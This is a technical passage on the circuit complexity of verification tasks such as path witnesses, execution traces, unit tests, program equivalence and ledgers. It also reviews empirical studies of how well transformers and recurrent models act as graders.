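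### Evidence that a path exists or doesn't

A claim that t is reachable from s is easy to check if it comes with the path. The grader has to confirm that the path starts at s, ends at t, and has an edge of the graph at each step. It can test all the steps at once and combine the results with an AND. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* to prove that checking a proposed chain of deductions is in TC0. Their theorem also covers graphs that a model memorized during training, although such a check can be only as reliable as the model's memory.

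The path can even omit up to k vertices in a row, for a constant k, because a circuit can try all of the roughly nᵏ ways to fill each gap in parallel. If the gaps can be arbitrarily long, filling one is as hard as the original problem.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Me Think!* that when two vertices s and t are disconnected, there is no path to certify the answer. A set of vertices can prove this instead if it contains s, omits t and has no edge leading out of it, because any path from s to t would have to leave the set. Whenever there is no path, the set of all vertices reachable from s meets these conditions.

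To check the set, an AC0 circuit tests every edge in parallel and rejects if any edge starts inside the set and ends outside it. In an undirected graph, it tests each edge in both directions. The set takes one bit per vertex, and an ordinary search from s finds it in linear time. So both answers have short witnesses that are easy to check, which is probably not true of satisfiability.

Several practical checks have this form:

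| Claim | Witness | What the grader tests in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets a permission through group memberships | the chain of groups | every step is a listed membership or grant |
| The user doesn't get it | a set with the user but without the permission | no membership or grant leads out of the set |
| A dependency list has a cycle | the packages on the cycle, in order | each depends on the next, and the last on the first |
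| The list has no cycle | a number for each package | each package has a higher number than those it depends on |
| A conclusion follows through cited lemmas | the lemmas in order | each follows from the starting facts or earlier lemmas |

Without a witness, finding cycles in a directed graph is as hard as reachability. To reduce reachability to finding cycles, we make n copies of the vertices, one per column, and add edges from each vertex to its own copy and its neighbours' copies in the next column. We then add one edge from t in the last column to s in the first. Every cycle must use this edge, so a cycle exists exactly when t is reachable from s.

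Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a chain of lemmas can be harder still. If each lemma depends on only one earlier result, the problem is directed reachability. If a lemma may depend on several results at once, the problem becomes P-hard, as Feng and colleagues show by a reduction from Horn satisfiability. The ordered list in the table still makes the check easy, provided each inference is easy to check. The order rules out circular support, as the numbering of gates does for circuits.

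### What trained transformers do with graphs

A model can answer many connectivity questions correctly without looking for a path. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether a path led from vertex s to vertex t in random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 one-way edges. It reached about 80 percent accuracy, classifying every connected pair correctly but only about 60 percent of the unconnected pairs. It seemed to answer "not connected" only if no edge left s or no edge entered t, a rule that alone gives about 82 percent accuracy. On graphs made of cycles, where every vertex has one edge in and one edge out, the model always answered "connected" and scored 50 percent. If it were used as a grader on such graphs, it would accept every false claim of a connection.

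To remove the shortcut, Abbe and colleagues designed a task on graphs with 2n vertices. Each graph is either one cycle of length 2n, with the two queried vertices on opposite sides, or two cycles of length n, with one queried vertex on each. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least n edges to learn anything about the answer. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters to answer directly, and the amount of training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. With 512 new examples per training step, the smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7 (only 14 vertices).

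The task is in TC0, so the limits of TC0 can't explain this failure. The input gives every edge a direction, so the edges define a permutation that sends each vertex to the next one on its cycle. A single cycle of length 2n is an odd permutation, and two cycles of length n form an even one. A threshold circuit can distinguish them by numbering the vertices, counting the pairs whose successors are in the opposite order, and checking whether the count is odd or even. With four vertices, the cycle 1→2→3→4→1 has three such pairs, and the cycles 1→2→1 and 3→4→3 have two.

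Abbe and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning, and they prove a theorem about a related task. The graph in this task has columns of three nodes joined by permutations, with the last column joined back to the first, and it forms either one cycle or three. The product of the permutations has the same sign in both cases, but a constant-depth threshold circuit can still tell them apart by computing the product itself, since S3 is solvable. According to the theorem, gradient descent with polynomial resources, starting from random weights, nevertheless fails to get noticeably beyond trivial accuracy. The theorem assumes that tokens can attend in both directions and that their position vectors are random, so it doesn't strictly apply to the GPT-2-style models.

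The choice of training examples also matters. A model trained on a mix of cycle tasks of every size from 2 to 7 began to learn size 7 within 30,000 steps.

Writing out the path made the cycle task easy to learn, but the models didn't always learn a general method. In one experiment, all graphs had 24 vertices, and the written path had 6 steps in training and 12 in testing. A model that could attend to everything it had written failed on the longer paths, while one that could attend only to the question and the current vertex succeeded, presumably because every step then looked the same.

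Mirtaheri and colleagues studied what a model has to write. In their task, s is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model must say which. The graphs are chains of junctions, each with a short route to the next junction, a long route and a dead end. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of written reasoning, then measured how often the output contained a valid trail of edges from s to a target. On the deepest graphs they tested, the results were:

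| Reasoning in the training examples | Outputs with a valid trail |
|---|---|
| The whole search, including wrong turns | 100% |
| A path found by a search, without the wrong turns | 11.16% |
| The shortest path | 0.0% |

The model trained on shortest paths succeeded about as often as random guessing at every junction would, which is once in 768 attempts on these graphs. It could follow edges but couldn't tell in advance which one led to the target. A written path is thus easy to check, but a model may need to write out a much longer search before it can produce one.

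Larger models also needed written steps. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave small graphs of this type to three open models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose above chance only after about a thousand tokens, partly because they used many of these to describe their plan. With long reasoning, they became very accurate. The theorems don't explain the failure without reasoning, since a model with dozens of layers has enough of them for the few rounds of doubling that such small graphs require.

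A majority vote over many answers helped little until each answer was long enough to be useful by itself. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that L is not contained in TC0. If each answer may use only a constant number of reasoning tokens, a vote among polynomially many answers stays close to 50 percent accuracy, because threshold gates can count the votes and the whole procedure therefore stays in TC0.

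*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* reports newer results on models that learn to write the steps themselves. The task was to find a variable's value from equations that define variables in terms of one another. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in the required format but not particular steps. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15, on a scale based on how much reasoning a problem takes. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9 percent accuracy, while an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2 percent. A mix that stopped at difficulty 10 still gave 91.6 percent.

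The researchers also examined 100 correct solutions to a version in which the relevant variables form a single chain. In 98, the model traced the chain back from the queried variable, then computed the values forwards.

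## Following a program's execution

A grader that judges code often has to work out what the code does. In the plainest form of this check, the grader receives a program, an input and a claimed output, and decides whether the program gives that output for that input. The program might be

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return 2 * y
```

and the claim f(3) = 8. A computer would run the program and compare the results, while a single-pass grader has only its fixed number of rounds.

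The difficulty of the check depends on what the programs are allowed to do. If the claim concerns one variable with few possible values, the parallel-copies proof applies, so checking the value is as hard as computing it.

### From swaps to unlimited loops

In this table, n is the length of the input:

| What the program may do | Example | Complexity of checking one final value |
|---|---|---|
| Swap values among five variables | `a, c = c, a` | NC1-complete |
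| Swap values among any number of variables | `x17, x402 = x402, x17` | L-complete |
| Apply Boolean operations to any number of variables | `g4 = g1 and g3` | P-complete |
| Repeat steps up to a polynomial limit | `for t in range(n**2): x = step(x)` | P-complete |
| Repeat steps without a limit | `while not done(x): x = step(x)` | undecidable |

Merrill and colleagues write the cup problem as Python code. The list `x = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]` represents the cups, with the 1 marking the ball, and each line after it swaps two entries. Checking where the 1 ends up is NC1-hard by Barrington's theorem.

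The check stays in NC1 even if the lines can do more than swap, as long as the number of variables and the set of values each can take are fixed. Five Boolean variables have 32 joint states, and a line such as `a = b and not c` maps each state to one of the 32. The circuit that multiplies permutations in pairs can also combine these maps, using a larger fixed table.

This method fails if the number of variables can grow, because the table becomes too large. Twenty variables have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. But an algorithm can follow one value through the swaps by storing the current line number and the name of the variable that holds the value. This takes O(log n) bits, so the check is in L.

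It is easiest to see why the check is also hard for L if the code copies values instead of swapping them. The translation is the one for graphs with columns of nodes, with a variable v(t, s) in place of the node for time t and state s. At the final time, the variable is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The program then works backwards in time with lines of the form

v(t, s) = v(t + 1, s′)

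where s′ is the state that follows s. At the end, the variable for the starting state at time 0 is 1 exactly when the algorithm accepts.

Swaps need a different translation, because two states of an algorithm can lead to the same next state, while a swap never merges or duplicates values. Cook and McKenzie (1987), in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space*, solve this problem by walking around a graph. They start with a graph that has no cycles, in which it is L-complete to decide whether two vertices are connected. Each edge has two ends, and each end gets a variable. The program repeats two rounds of swaps:

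1. At every vertex, each value moves to the next edge end around that vertex.
2. On every edge, the two ends swap their values.

A marked value then travels through the graph like a person walking through a maze with one hand on the wall. In a graph with the edges ab, bc, bf and cd, a value that starts at a visits b, c, d, c, b, f and b, then returns to a after eight repetitions. It reaches every vertex connected to a and no others. To decide whether u and v are connected, a circuit can check one program for each possible number of repetitions in parallel, and accept if any of them takes the marked value from u to v.

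Cook and McKenzie conclude that multiplying a list of permutations of n points is L-complete under NC1 reductions. Immerman and Landau, in *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication*, show that AC0 reductions are enough, even if each output bit may depend on only one input bit. A perfect single-pass grader for swaps among many variables would therefore put all of L in TC0.

Swaps and copies only move values around. Code that computes new values from old ones is harder to check, even if it has no loops. The discount rule for students and people over 65 takes four lines:

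```
g1 = x or y
g2 = x and z
g3 = not g2
g4 = g1 and g3
```

Any Boolean circuit can be written as code like this, with one line per gate, so checking the last value is the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. The difficulty depends on the amount of memory, since the same operations on a fixed number of Boolean variables give only a problem in NC1.

Adding an `if` to the swaps has the same effect. Suppose a program with many Boolean variables may contain lines such as

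```
if c: a, b = b, a
```

If b starts at 0, it ends as "a and c". If a starts at 0 and b at 1, a ends as a copy of c and b as "not c". These operations are enough to build any circuit, so allowing conditional swaps makes the problem P-complete instead of L-complete.

A loop makes a program shorter, but if the number of steps is polynomial, the check is still in P because running the program takes polynomial time. This assumes that each step does only a little work, which may not hold if the numbers grow quickly. Starting from x = 2, forty repetitions of `x = x * x` give a number with about a trillion bits.

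Real programs can exceed a polynomial limit because a large number takes few digits to write. The line `for t in range(10**9):` has 22 characters and repeats its body a billion times. If the question gives the step limit in decimal, the check for general programs is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. By the time hierarchy theorem, EXP is larger than P, while everything a log-precision transformer computes in one pass is in P. So no single-pass grader can do this check without error, even if TC0 equals NC1.

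Without a step limit, no grader of any kind can be perfect. Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, let alone what it outputs. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that the problem is undecidable even for programs with only two variables, if those variables can hold integers of any size.

### Checking a trace line by line

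The check becomes much easier if the answer includes an execution trace, a record of the program's state after each step. The state consists of the values of all variables and the number of the next line to run. A circuit can check in parallel that each state follows from the previous one. It also compares the first state with the input and the last with the claimed output. AC0 circuits can check steps that copy, compare or add, but checking multiplication requires threshold gates.

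Such traces are long. A run of 1,000 steps with 100 variables produces 100,000 values, and most of them only repeat the previous state. A shorter trace logs just the values that each step reads and writes. The state before a step is then no longer in one place, because the step may read a value that the program wrote thousands of steps earlier. The grader needs two tests for each step:

- The value written must follow from the values read.
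- Each value read must match the last earlier write to the same variable.

A circuit can find the last earlier write in constant depth, without searching the steps one after another. Suppose step i reads the value u from the variable v. The read is correct if some step j before i writes u to v, and no step between j and i writes to v. The input values count as writes before the first step. The circuit tries every j with an OR gate, and for each j it tests all the steps in between with an AND gate. Immerman and Landau explain that, in general, AC0 circuits can test exactly the properties that first-order logic can express, because "there is" becomes an OR over all positions and "for all" becomes an AND. A log of n steps needs at most about n³ comparisons.

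The following log has six steps and ends with the claim that d = 13. One entry is wrong.

| Step | Line of code | Values read | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = 2` | none | a = 2 |
| 2 | `b = a + 3` | a = 2 | b = 5 |
| 3 | `a = b * 2` | b = 5 | a = 10 |
| 4 | `c = a + b` | a = 2, b = 5 | c = 7 |
| 5 | `b = c - 1` | c = 7 | b = 6 |
| 6 | `d = b + c` | b = 6, c = 7 | d = 13 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but step 4 fails the test. It reads a = 2, the value written in step 1, although step 3 had since changed a to 10. The correct values are c = 15, then b = 14, then d = 29.

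Changing one entry to hide the error creates another error. If step 4 reads a = 10 and still writes c = 7, its sum is wrong, and if step 3 writes a = 2 instead, its product is wrong. In general, the first entry that differs from the true run must fail one of the two tests, because all the entries before it are correct. A log that passes every test therefore gives the true result.

Logs of real programs need more entries. After an `if` or a `while`, the log must record the number of the next line, so that the grader can check it against the logged value of the condition. For a list entry such as `x[i]`, the log must record which position i referred to, so that the grader can find earlier writes to the same position. If the program calls functions, each call has its own local variables, and the grader must match every return with its call. This is the same problem as matching brackets, so the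 check is in TC0 rather than AC0.

Sometimes the final state already contains the whole trace. The code for the discount rule never overwrites a variable, so a claim that lists all the final values is as easy to check as a witness for Tseitin's clauses.

This method works for every kind of program in the first table, even those with unlimited loops, because any run that stops has a finite trace. But a run of a billion steps has a trace with a billion entries, and no computable bound limits the length of the trace for a program with unlimited loops. No finite trace of a program's run can prove that the program never stops.

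### Python sessions with occasional prints

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a trace a model needs. They turned the word problem for S5 into interactive Python sessions. Each session assigns values to five variables, rearranges the values many times and prints part of the state at regular intervals. The models learned to predict the next token of the session, as in ordinary language-model training. They had to work out each printed value from the commands and earlier prints, without writing any reasoning first.

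The prints show only part of the state because a model shown the full state could ignore everything before the latest print. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a transformer with about 600 million parameters, on sessions of 64 commands. They varied how often the prints appeared, from after every command to after every fourth. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as the prints became rarer. When a command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model did not learn the task.

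A rough calculation shows how much the prints help. Suppose each print shows one of the five variables, chosen at random. To predict a value, a model can trace it back through the commands until it reaches a variable printed at that point. Each print has a one in five chance of showing the right variable, so the model goes back about five prints on average. This means composing about five commands if there is a print after each one, and about twenty if there is a print after every fourth.

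Even the full 64 permutations need only six rounds of doubling, well within the number of layers in Qwen3-0.6B, so the limit on constant-depth circuits can't explain the failure. More likely, training didn't find a method that the model could have expressed.

In a separate experiment, Siems and colleagues compared a transformer with DeltaNet, a recurrent network that stores its state in a matrix H. For each token, DeltaNet computes a direction k, new content v and a number β, and updates the matrix by

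H ← (I − β·k·kᵀ)·H + β·k·vᵀ

Here k has length 1 and I is the identity matrix. If β = 1, the update erases what H stores in the direction k and replaces it with v. The original DeltaNet restricts β to values from 0 to 1. An extended version allows values up to 2, and this makes swaps possible. For five variables, let β = 2, v = 0 and

k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2

Then the update is a reflection that swaps the first and third rows of H and leaves the others unchanged. The original version can't make this swap because it can only shrink what H stores in the direction k.

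The researchers trained a transformer and both versions of DeltaNet from scratch, each with about 280 million parameters. Training began with sessions of 8 commands and a print after each, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a print after every eighth. Each command could rearrange all five variables. In tests with 128 commands and a print after every sixteenth, only the extended DeltaNet tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The transformer hadn't learned the task even at the lengths it trained on.

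The extended DeltaNet seems to use the reflection. One of its attention-like heads almost always set β close to 2. The researchers restricted β to the original range in one head at a time, and accuracy dropped only when they restricted this head.

S4 and Mamba are also recurrent, updating a state token by token, but Merrill and colleagues prove that both are limited to TC0. S4 multiplies its state by the same matrix each time, and Mamba uses diagonal matrices, whose products require only multiplying ordinary numbers. Both kinds of product can be computed in TC0. DeltaNet's matrices depend on the input and aren't diagonal, so multiplying many of them can encode the S5 word problem.

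The extended DeltaNet could see every command in these sessions, but real code may hide what happened. After the line

```
if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a
```

a model can't know the order of a and b. It has to store a probability for each possible state, set some of them to zero after a print, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. Siems and colleagues point out that a linear update such as DeltaNet's can't do the rescaling.

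In one of their examples, a program swaps the second and third of three values with probability one half in each round, then prints the second variable, which always turns out to hold its original value. The third value must then be in its original place too, but the number that represents this certainty in H halves each round. After 20 rounds it is about one in a million, and eventually it rounds to zero. The researchers found this problem in two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so a different representation might avoid it.

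### A model that writes its own trace

A model that writes out each state doesn't have to track a long series of changes in one pass. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied a transformer that learned from Python execution traces to predict how a program runs, known as a code world model. At each step, it writes the line that runs next and the values of the variables, with two dots for any value that hasn't changed. It reads this text before writing the next step. The limits on single-pass graders therefore don't apply to it, and its mistakes need other explanations.

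Rahmani first tested the model on CruxEval-O, which asks for the outputs of 800 short Python functions. It got 85.0 percent right and 14.2 percent wrong. In the other 0.8 percent of cases, the trace exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Rahmani used in the same way, the model gave a wrong answer in 4.5 percent of cases and ran out of tokens in 4.1 percent.

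Strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs on CruxEval-O but 73 percent of the failures. Rahmani attributes this to the way the model's tokenizer splits text. For example, the tokenizer encodes "-." as a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when it encodes the string "a-.-.b". A model that has to split the string at "-." therefore can't find the separator by looking for its token.

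Errors with strings also built up quickly when one function took another's output as its input. Rahmani chose 15 string functions that the model could apply correctly at least 90 percent of the time. Its average accuracy on them was 95.3 percent, so if the errors were independent, it would apply five in a row correctly about 79 percent of the time. Its actual accuracy was 75 percent for two functions in a row and 25 percent for five.

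The model made no errors on chains of five functions for any of seven other kinds of data, including numbers, lists and Boolean values. This suggests that strings were the problem rather than the number of functions. But the comparison is imperfect because there were only ten tests for each kind of data, and some of the functions were trivial, such as `x and True`.

Rahmani also rewrote the programs the model had failed on, storing intermediate results from nested expressions in separate variables so that they appeared in the trace. Accuracy on CruxEval-O rose from 85.0 to 90.4 percent. Some failures therefore came from missing intermediate values, even though the model was already writing a trace. But Rahmani rewrote only the failed programs, so we don't know whether the change would have caused errors on programs the model had answered correctly. Longer traces also reach the token limit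 sooner.

Rahmani tested long runs on code that rearranges five variables between 8 and 128 times, a version of the benchmark by Siems and colleagues. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, even though it wrote out the state after each one. The main cause was that the model miscopied the program, writing a command that wasn't the next one, which made all the later states wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, so that the model only had to write the states, its accuracy was still 90 percent at 128 steps. If errors are independent and never cancel out, the model must have updated the state correctly in about 99.9 percent of steps.

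GPT-5 was also less accurate on longer programs in this test. Its instructions were to give only the final values, but GPT-5 can reason before it answers, so the result isn't clear evidence of what it can do in a single pass.

The code world model failed most often at finding the next command, even though this requires no composition of permutations. Many of the lines look alike, which may make them easy to confuse. A grader checking a finished trace has a similar task, because it must confirm that each logged command is the one the program would run next. Constant-depth circuits can check every step in parallel, but Rahmani's results suggest that a trained transformer might still compare a step with the wrong line.

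## Which grading jobs contain these problems

Few grading jobs mention permutations, formulas or graphs, but many contain one of these problems in another form. A job contains a problem if the problem reduces to it. Three questions help to find such a reduction:

1. Does the verdict depend on a chain of steps that grows with the input?
2. Are the intermediate states absent from the text?
3. Can someone write the hard instances of a known problem in the job's own format?

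If no chain grows, a fixed number of rounds is usually enough. If the text contains the intermediate states, a circuit can usually check all the steps at once. A long chain with missing states may still have a shortcut, so the proof depends on the third question, where a yes means that the reduction exists.

The final balance on a bank statement is a sum, so threshold gates can compute it in constant depth however many deposits and withdrawals the statement lists. Many statements don't print the balance after each transaction, but the circuit doesn't need those intermediate balances. By contrast, nobody knows how to write the S5 word problem as a list of amounts to add, and doing so with an AC0 circuit would prove that TC0 = NC1.

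### A unit test that multiplies permutations

Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns a list of five items unchanged, and a grader has to predict whether a submission passes its unit test. Any word over S5 can become such a submission, with one line of code per permutation. Take the word a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹ from Barrington's AND gate, where a = (1 2 3 4 5) and b = (1 3 5 4 2):

```
def f(x):
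    p, q, r, s, t = x
    p, q, r, s, t = t, p, q, r, s
    p, q, r, s, t = q, s, p, t, r
    p, q, r, s, t = q, r, s, t, p
    p, q, r, s, t = r, p, t, q, s
    return [p, q, r, s, t]

assert f([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
```

Each of the 120 permutations has its own fixed line. The line for g moves the value in position i to position g(i), so the line for a moves the first value to second place, the second to third, and so on. After the last line, the value that started in position i is in the position to which the product of the whole word sends i. The five values are all different, so the list ends up unchanged, and the test passes, exactly when the product is e, which leaves every position fixed.

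In the example, the four lines turn the list into

- [5, 1, 2, 3, 4]
- [1, 3, 5, 4, 2]
- [3, 5, 4, 2, 1]
- [4, 3, 1, 5, 2]

and the test fails. This is the AND gate with both inputs equal to 1, and with any other inputs the test would pass. Longer submissions of the same kind can encode any circuit in NC1.

An AC0 circuit can do the translation. All the lines have the same length, so each character of the submission depends on at most one permutation in the word, and the first lines and the test never change. So if a single-pass grader correctly predicted the result of every such test, TC0 would equal NC1.

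The function only rearranges values, so one test with five different values shows what it does to every list. Judging whether the submission meets its specification is therefore as hard as predicting the result of that test. Adding tests doesn't change the complexity class, because a circuit can evaluate them in parallel and combine the results with an AND.

With more powerful code, predicting test results becomes harder in the same way as checking a claimed output.

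### Whether two programs agree

A grader may also have to compare a submission with a reference solution, or decide whether a rewritten function still behaves like the original. For the rearranging functions above, this is the word problem again, because f is correct exactly when it agrees with a function that returns its input unchanged.

The job becomes much harder when the programs can compute. Consider programs without loops that take n Boolean inputs and return true or false. Any formula can be such a program. Comparing it with

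```
def g(*x):
    return False
```

reveals whether the formula is unsatisfiable, because the two programs agree on every input only if no assignment makes the formula true. Deciding agreement is therefore coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have witnesses that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Here the witness is an input on which the programs differ, and a grader can check it by following both programs on that input.

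An execution trace doesn't help much with a claim that two programs agree on every input, because each trace covers only one input. Programs that take 40 Boolean variables have about a trillion possible inputs. If one program returns true for exactly one of them, nearly any set of tests would fail to distinguish it from `return False`. There are other ways to prove agreement, but unless NP = coNP, some pairs of equivalent programs have no proof that is both short and easy to check. Writing out more steps could make answers to the earlier problems easy to check, but here even someone with unlimited computing power may be unable to do that.

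Checking whether two programs with loops agree on every input is undecidable, even if both programs always stop. For any program M that takes no input, let A(x) run M for x steps and return 1 if M has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. Let B(x) always return 0. A and B agree on every x exactly when M never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

### Data flow across function calls

Security reviewers often ask whether a value from an untrusted source, such as a web form, can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query. They usually assume that any branch can be taken. Within one function, the check is then directed reachability in a graph where each vertex is a variable at a particular place in the code and each edge is a possible copy, so it is NL-complete.

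Function calls make it P-complete, as Thomas Reps proved in 1996 for a broad family of such analyses. A short translation from circuits shows why. Turn every gate into a function that passes its argument on if the gate's value is 1, and loses it if the value is 0:

```
def g1(x): return x            # input bit 1
def g2(x): return 0            # input bit 0
def g3(x): return g1(g2(x))    # g1 and g2
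def g4(x):                     # g1 or g3
    if test(): return g1(x)
    return g3(x)
```

In g3, the argument has to get through both g2 and g1, so nested calls compute AND. In g4, it can take either branch, so a choice computes OR. g2 drops the value, so g3 does too, but g4 can pass it on through g1. Evaluating circuits with only AND and OR gates is P-complete, so deciding whether user input can get through the last function is also P-complete.

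The calls matter because a value that enters a shared function from one place must return to the same place. A plain graph search doesn't enforce this, so it may report a path that enters g1 from g3 and returns to g4.

A reviewer can make the check easy by listing the functions that pass their argument on, ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. The grader then tests all the functions in parallel. To show that a value can't get through, the reviewer must list every such function, and the grader must also confirm that no other function meets the conditions.

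Extra evidence of this kind helps only if the grader checks it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models notes from a program that analyses C and C++ functions. The notes listed the safety checks that protected each operation. Eleven model configurations made 16,572 judgments across 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Notes that falsely listed a missing safety check as present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, even though the models were also given the code. False notes that reported a problem did much less damage, because the models disputed them more often.

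### Ledgers, file systems and agent logs

A small change to a ledger's rules can move the problem of checking it from TC0 to a class believed to be larger. If an entry can transfer the entire balance of one account to another, checking a final balance is L-complete, as is following a value through code that copies variables. In the reduction, each account represents one state of a logarithmic-memory algorithm at one time, and the transfers move a single dollar through the states that the algorithm reaches.

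File systems work in the same way. A script of commands that move and copy files can exchange the contents of two files with a temporary name:

```
mv a tmp
mv b a
mv tmp b
```

With five files, finding the final contents of one of them is the cup problem. With any number of files, it is L-complete.

Checking an account that declines withdrawals it can't cover is harder still, even though each entry is an ordinary subtraction, because such an account can evaluate circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. One example is the circuit g₁ = NAND(x, y) and g₂ = NAND(g₁, z), with x = y = z = 1. The opening balance is 221. The hundreds digit is the number of true inputs to g₁. The tens digit is the number of true inputs to g₂ if g₁ is true, and the units digit is the output of the circuit if g₂ is true.

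| Withdrawal | Purpose | Result | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | if both inputs of g₁ are 1, correct the assumption that g₁ is true | paid | 11 |
| 100 | clear the hundreds digit if it is still 1 | declined | 11 |
| 21 | if both inputs of g₂ are 1, correct the assumption that g₂ is true | declined | 11 |
| 10 | clear the tens digit if it is still 1 | paid | 1 |

The final balance is the value of g₂, which is 1. If x were 0, the opening balance would be 121. The bank would decline 210, pay 100 and 21, and leave a balance of 0, which is again correct. Any NAND circuit can be encoded this way, with one digit and two withdrawals per gate, so checking the final balance is P-complete. Howard Karloff and Walter Ruzzo proved in 1989 that a closely related problem, taking remainders repeatedly, is also P-complete.

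Real ledgers are much easier to check than this suggests. A circuit with 1,000 gates would need amounts of about 1,000 digits. If the amounts have only O(log n) digits, the balance fits in logarithmic memory and the check is in L.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, and some parts of its log are easy to check while others are hard. A circuit can check each command separately if the log shows the relevant state after every command. If the log lists only the commands, the grader has to work out their combined effect, as it would when checking a program.

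In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge such logs. They used 200 attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the model scored the successful one higher 73 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the scoring method. They prompted the model to analyse both attempts before scoring them. The accuracy figures aren't broken down by the number of commands, so it is unclear whether longer logs were harder to judge.

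### Arithmetic, proofs and formats

Marking a nested arithmetic expression modulo a fixed prime is NC1-complete, because such expressions can encode Boolean formulas. Marking one long sum or product is in TC0. Asking pupils to show their working makes the marking easier as well as more informative, because a circuit can compare all neighbouring lines in parallel if each line replaces one small bracket by its value.

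A proof with every step written out is the best case for a grader. In a typical formal system, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as inferring B from "A" and "if A then B". A circuit can compare these texts character by character and find where subformulas begin and end by counting brackets, so the check is in TC0. This is true even for proofs of very hard theorems, but those proofs may be too long to write. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that some unsatisfiable formulas need exponentially long proofs in resolution, a simple system in which each step combines two clauses.

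Proofs that people and computers exchange often skip steps. A mathematician writes "by induction" or "a short calculation shows". Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, may accept a step because both sides of an equation compute to the same value. The checker then has to run the computation, so checking a single line can take any number of steps.

Most checks of length, format and quotation do not contain these problems. TC0 circuits can count words and match brackets, including the two types used in the data format JSON. To check a quotation, a circuit compares it with the source at every possible starting position in parallel.

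Some format checks that use regular expressions are an exception. A regular expression is a pattern that a program with a fixed amount of memory can match by reading the text once. Most everyday patterns, such as four digits followed by a hyphen and two more digits, need only constant depth. But a program can also track a running product in S5 with a fixed amount of memory, because the product is always one of 120 permutations. So some regular expression matches exactly the words over S5 with product e, and checking this format is NC1-complete.

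| Job | What the grader receives | Verdict | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed output | a program, an input and an output | the output is right | NC1-complete with five Boolean variables; P-complete with any number and a polynomial step limit; undecidable without a limit |
| Unit tests without running them | a program and tests | all tests pass | the same as for a claimed output |
| Program equivalence | two loop-free Boolean programs | they agree on every input | coNP-complete |
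| Program equivalence | two programs with loops | they agree on every input | undecidable |
| Data flow | one function | a value can reach a given place | NL-complete |
| Data flow | many functions that call one another | a value can reach a given place | P-complete |
| Ledger | deposits and withdrawals, all paid | the final balance is right | in TC0 |
| Ledger | transfers of entire balances | the final balance is right | L-complete |
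| Ledger | withdrawals, some declined | the final balance is right | P-complete |
| File system | commands that move or copy files | a file has the stated contents | L-complete |
| Agent log | commands and the state after each | the final state is right | in TC0 if each command is simple |
| Nested arithmetic | an expression modulo a fixed prime | the value is right | NC1-complete |
| Worked arithmetic | the expression and every small step | the value is right | in TC0 |
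| Formal proof | every step and the rule it uses | the proof is valid | in TC0 |
| Length, quotation, common formats | a text and the requirement | the text meets it | in TC0 |

### Models that judge code without running it

Several benchmarks test how well language models judge code by reading it. None was designed to test circuit depth, and they differ in whether the model may reason in writing before judging.

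The earliest large grading job of this kind is from Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*. They collected 1,860 solutions that language models had written for 457 programming problems and asked 12 models to choose a verdict from a list. In the easiest version, the choices were correct code, code that doesn't compile, and code with other errors. In the hardest, the model also had to say whether the code gave wrong answers, crashed, ran too long, or did some combination of these.

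GPT-4o had the highest accuracy in the easiest version, 84.3 percent. But 81.2 percent of the solutions belonged to the third category, so always choosing that verdict would have been nearly as accurate. In the hardest version, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right verdict 30.9 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common verdict would have been right 25.5 percent of the time.

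The main test contained no example of step-by-step reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues added one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in the hardest version and worse in the easiest than they did with an example that gave only the verdict. The researchers didn't count the steps in the solutions, but they sorted the problems by difficulty and found that solutions to harder problems weren't consistently harder to judge. These models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

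*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 82 percent. The smaller and larger versions of AceCodeRM, a model that directly outputs a score for each answer, averaged 53 and 55 percent.

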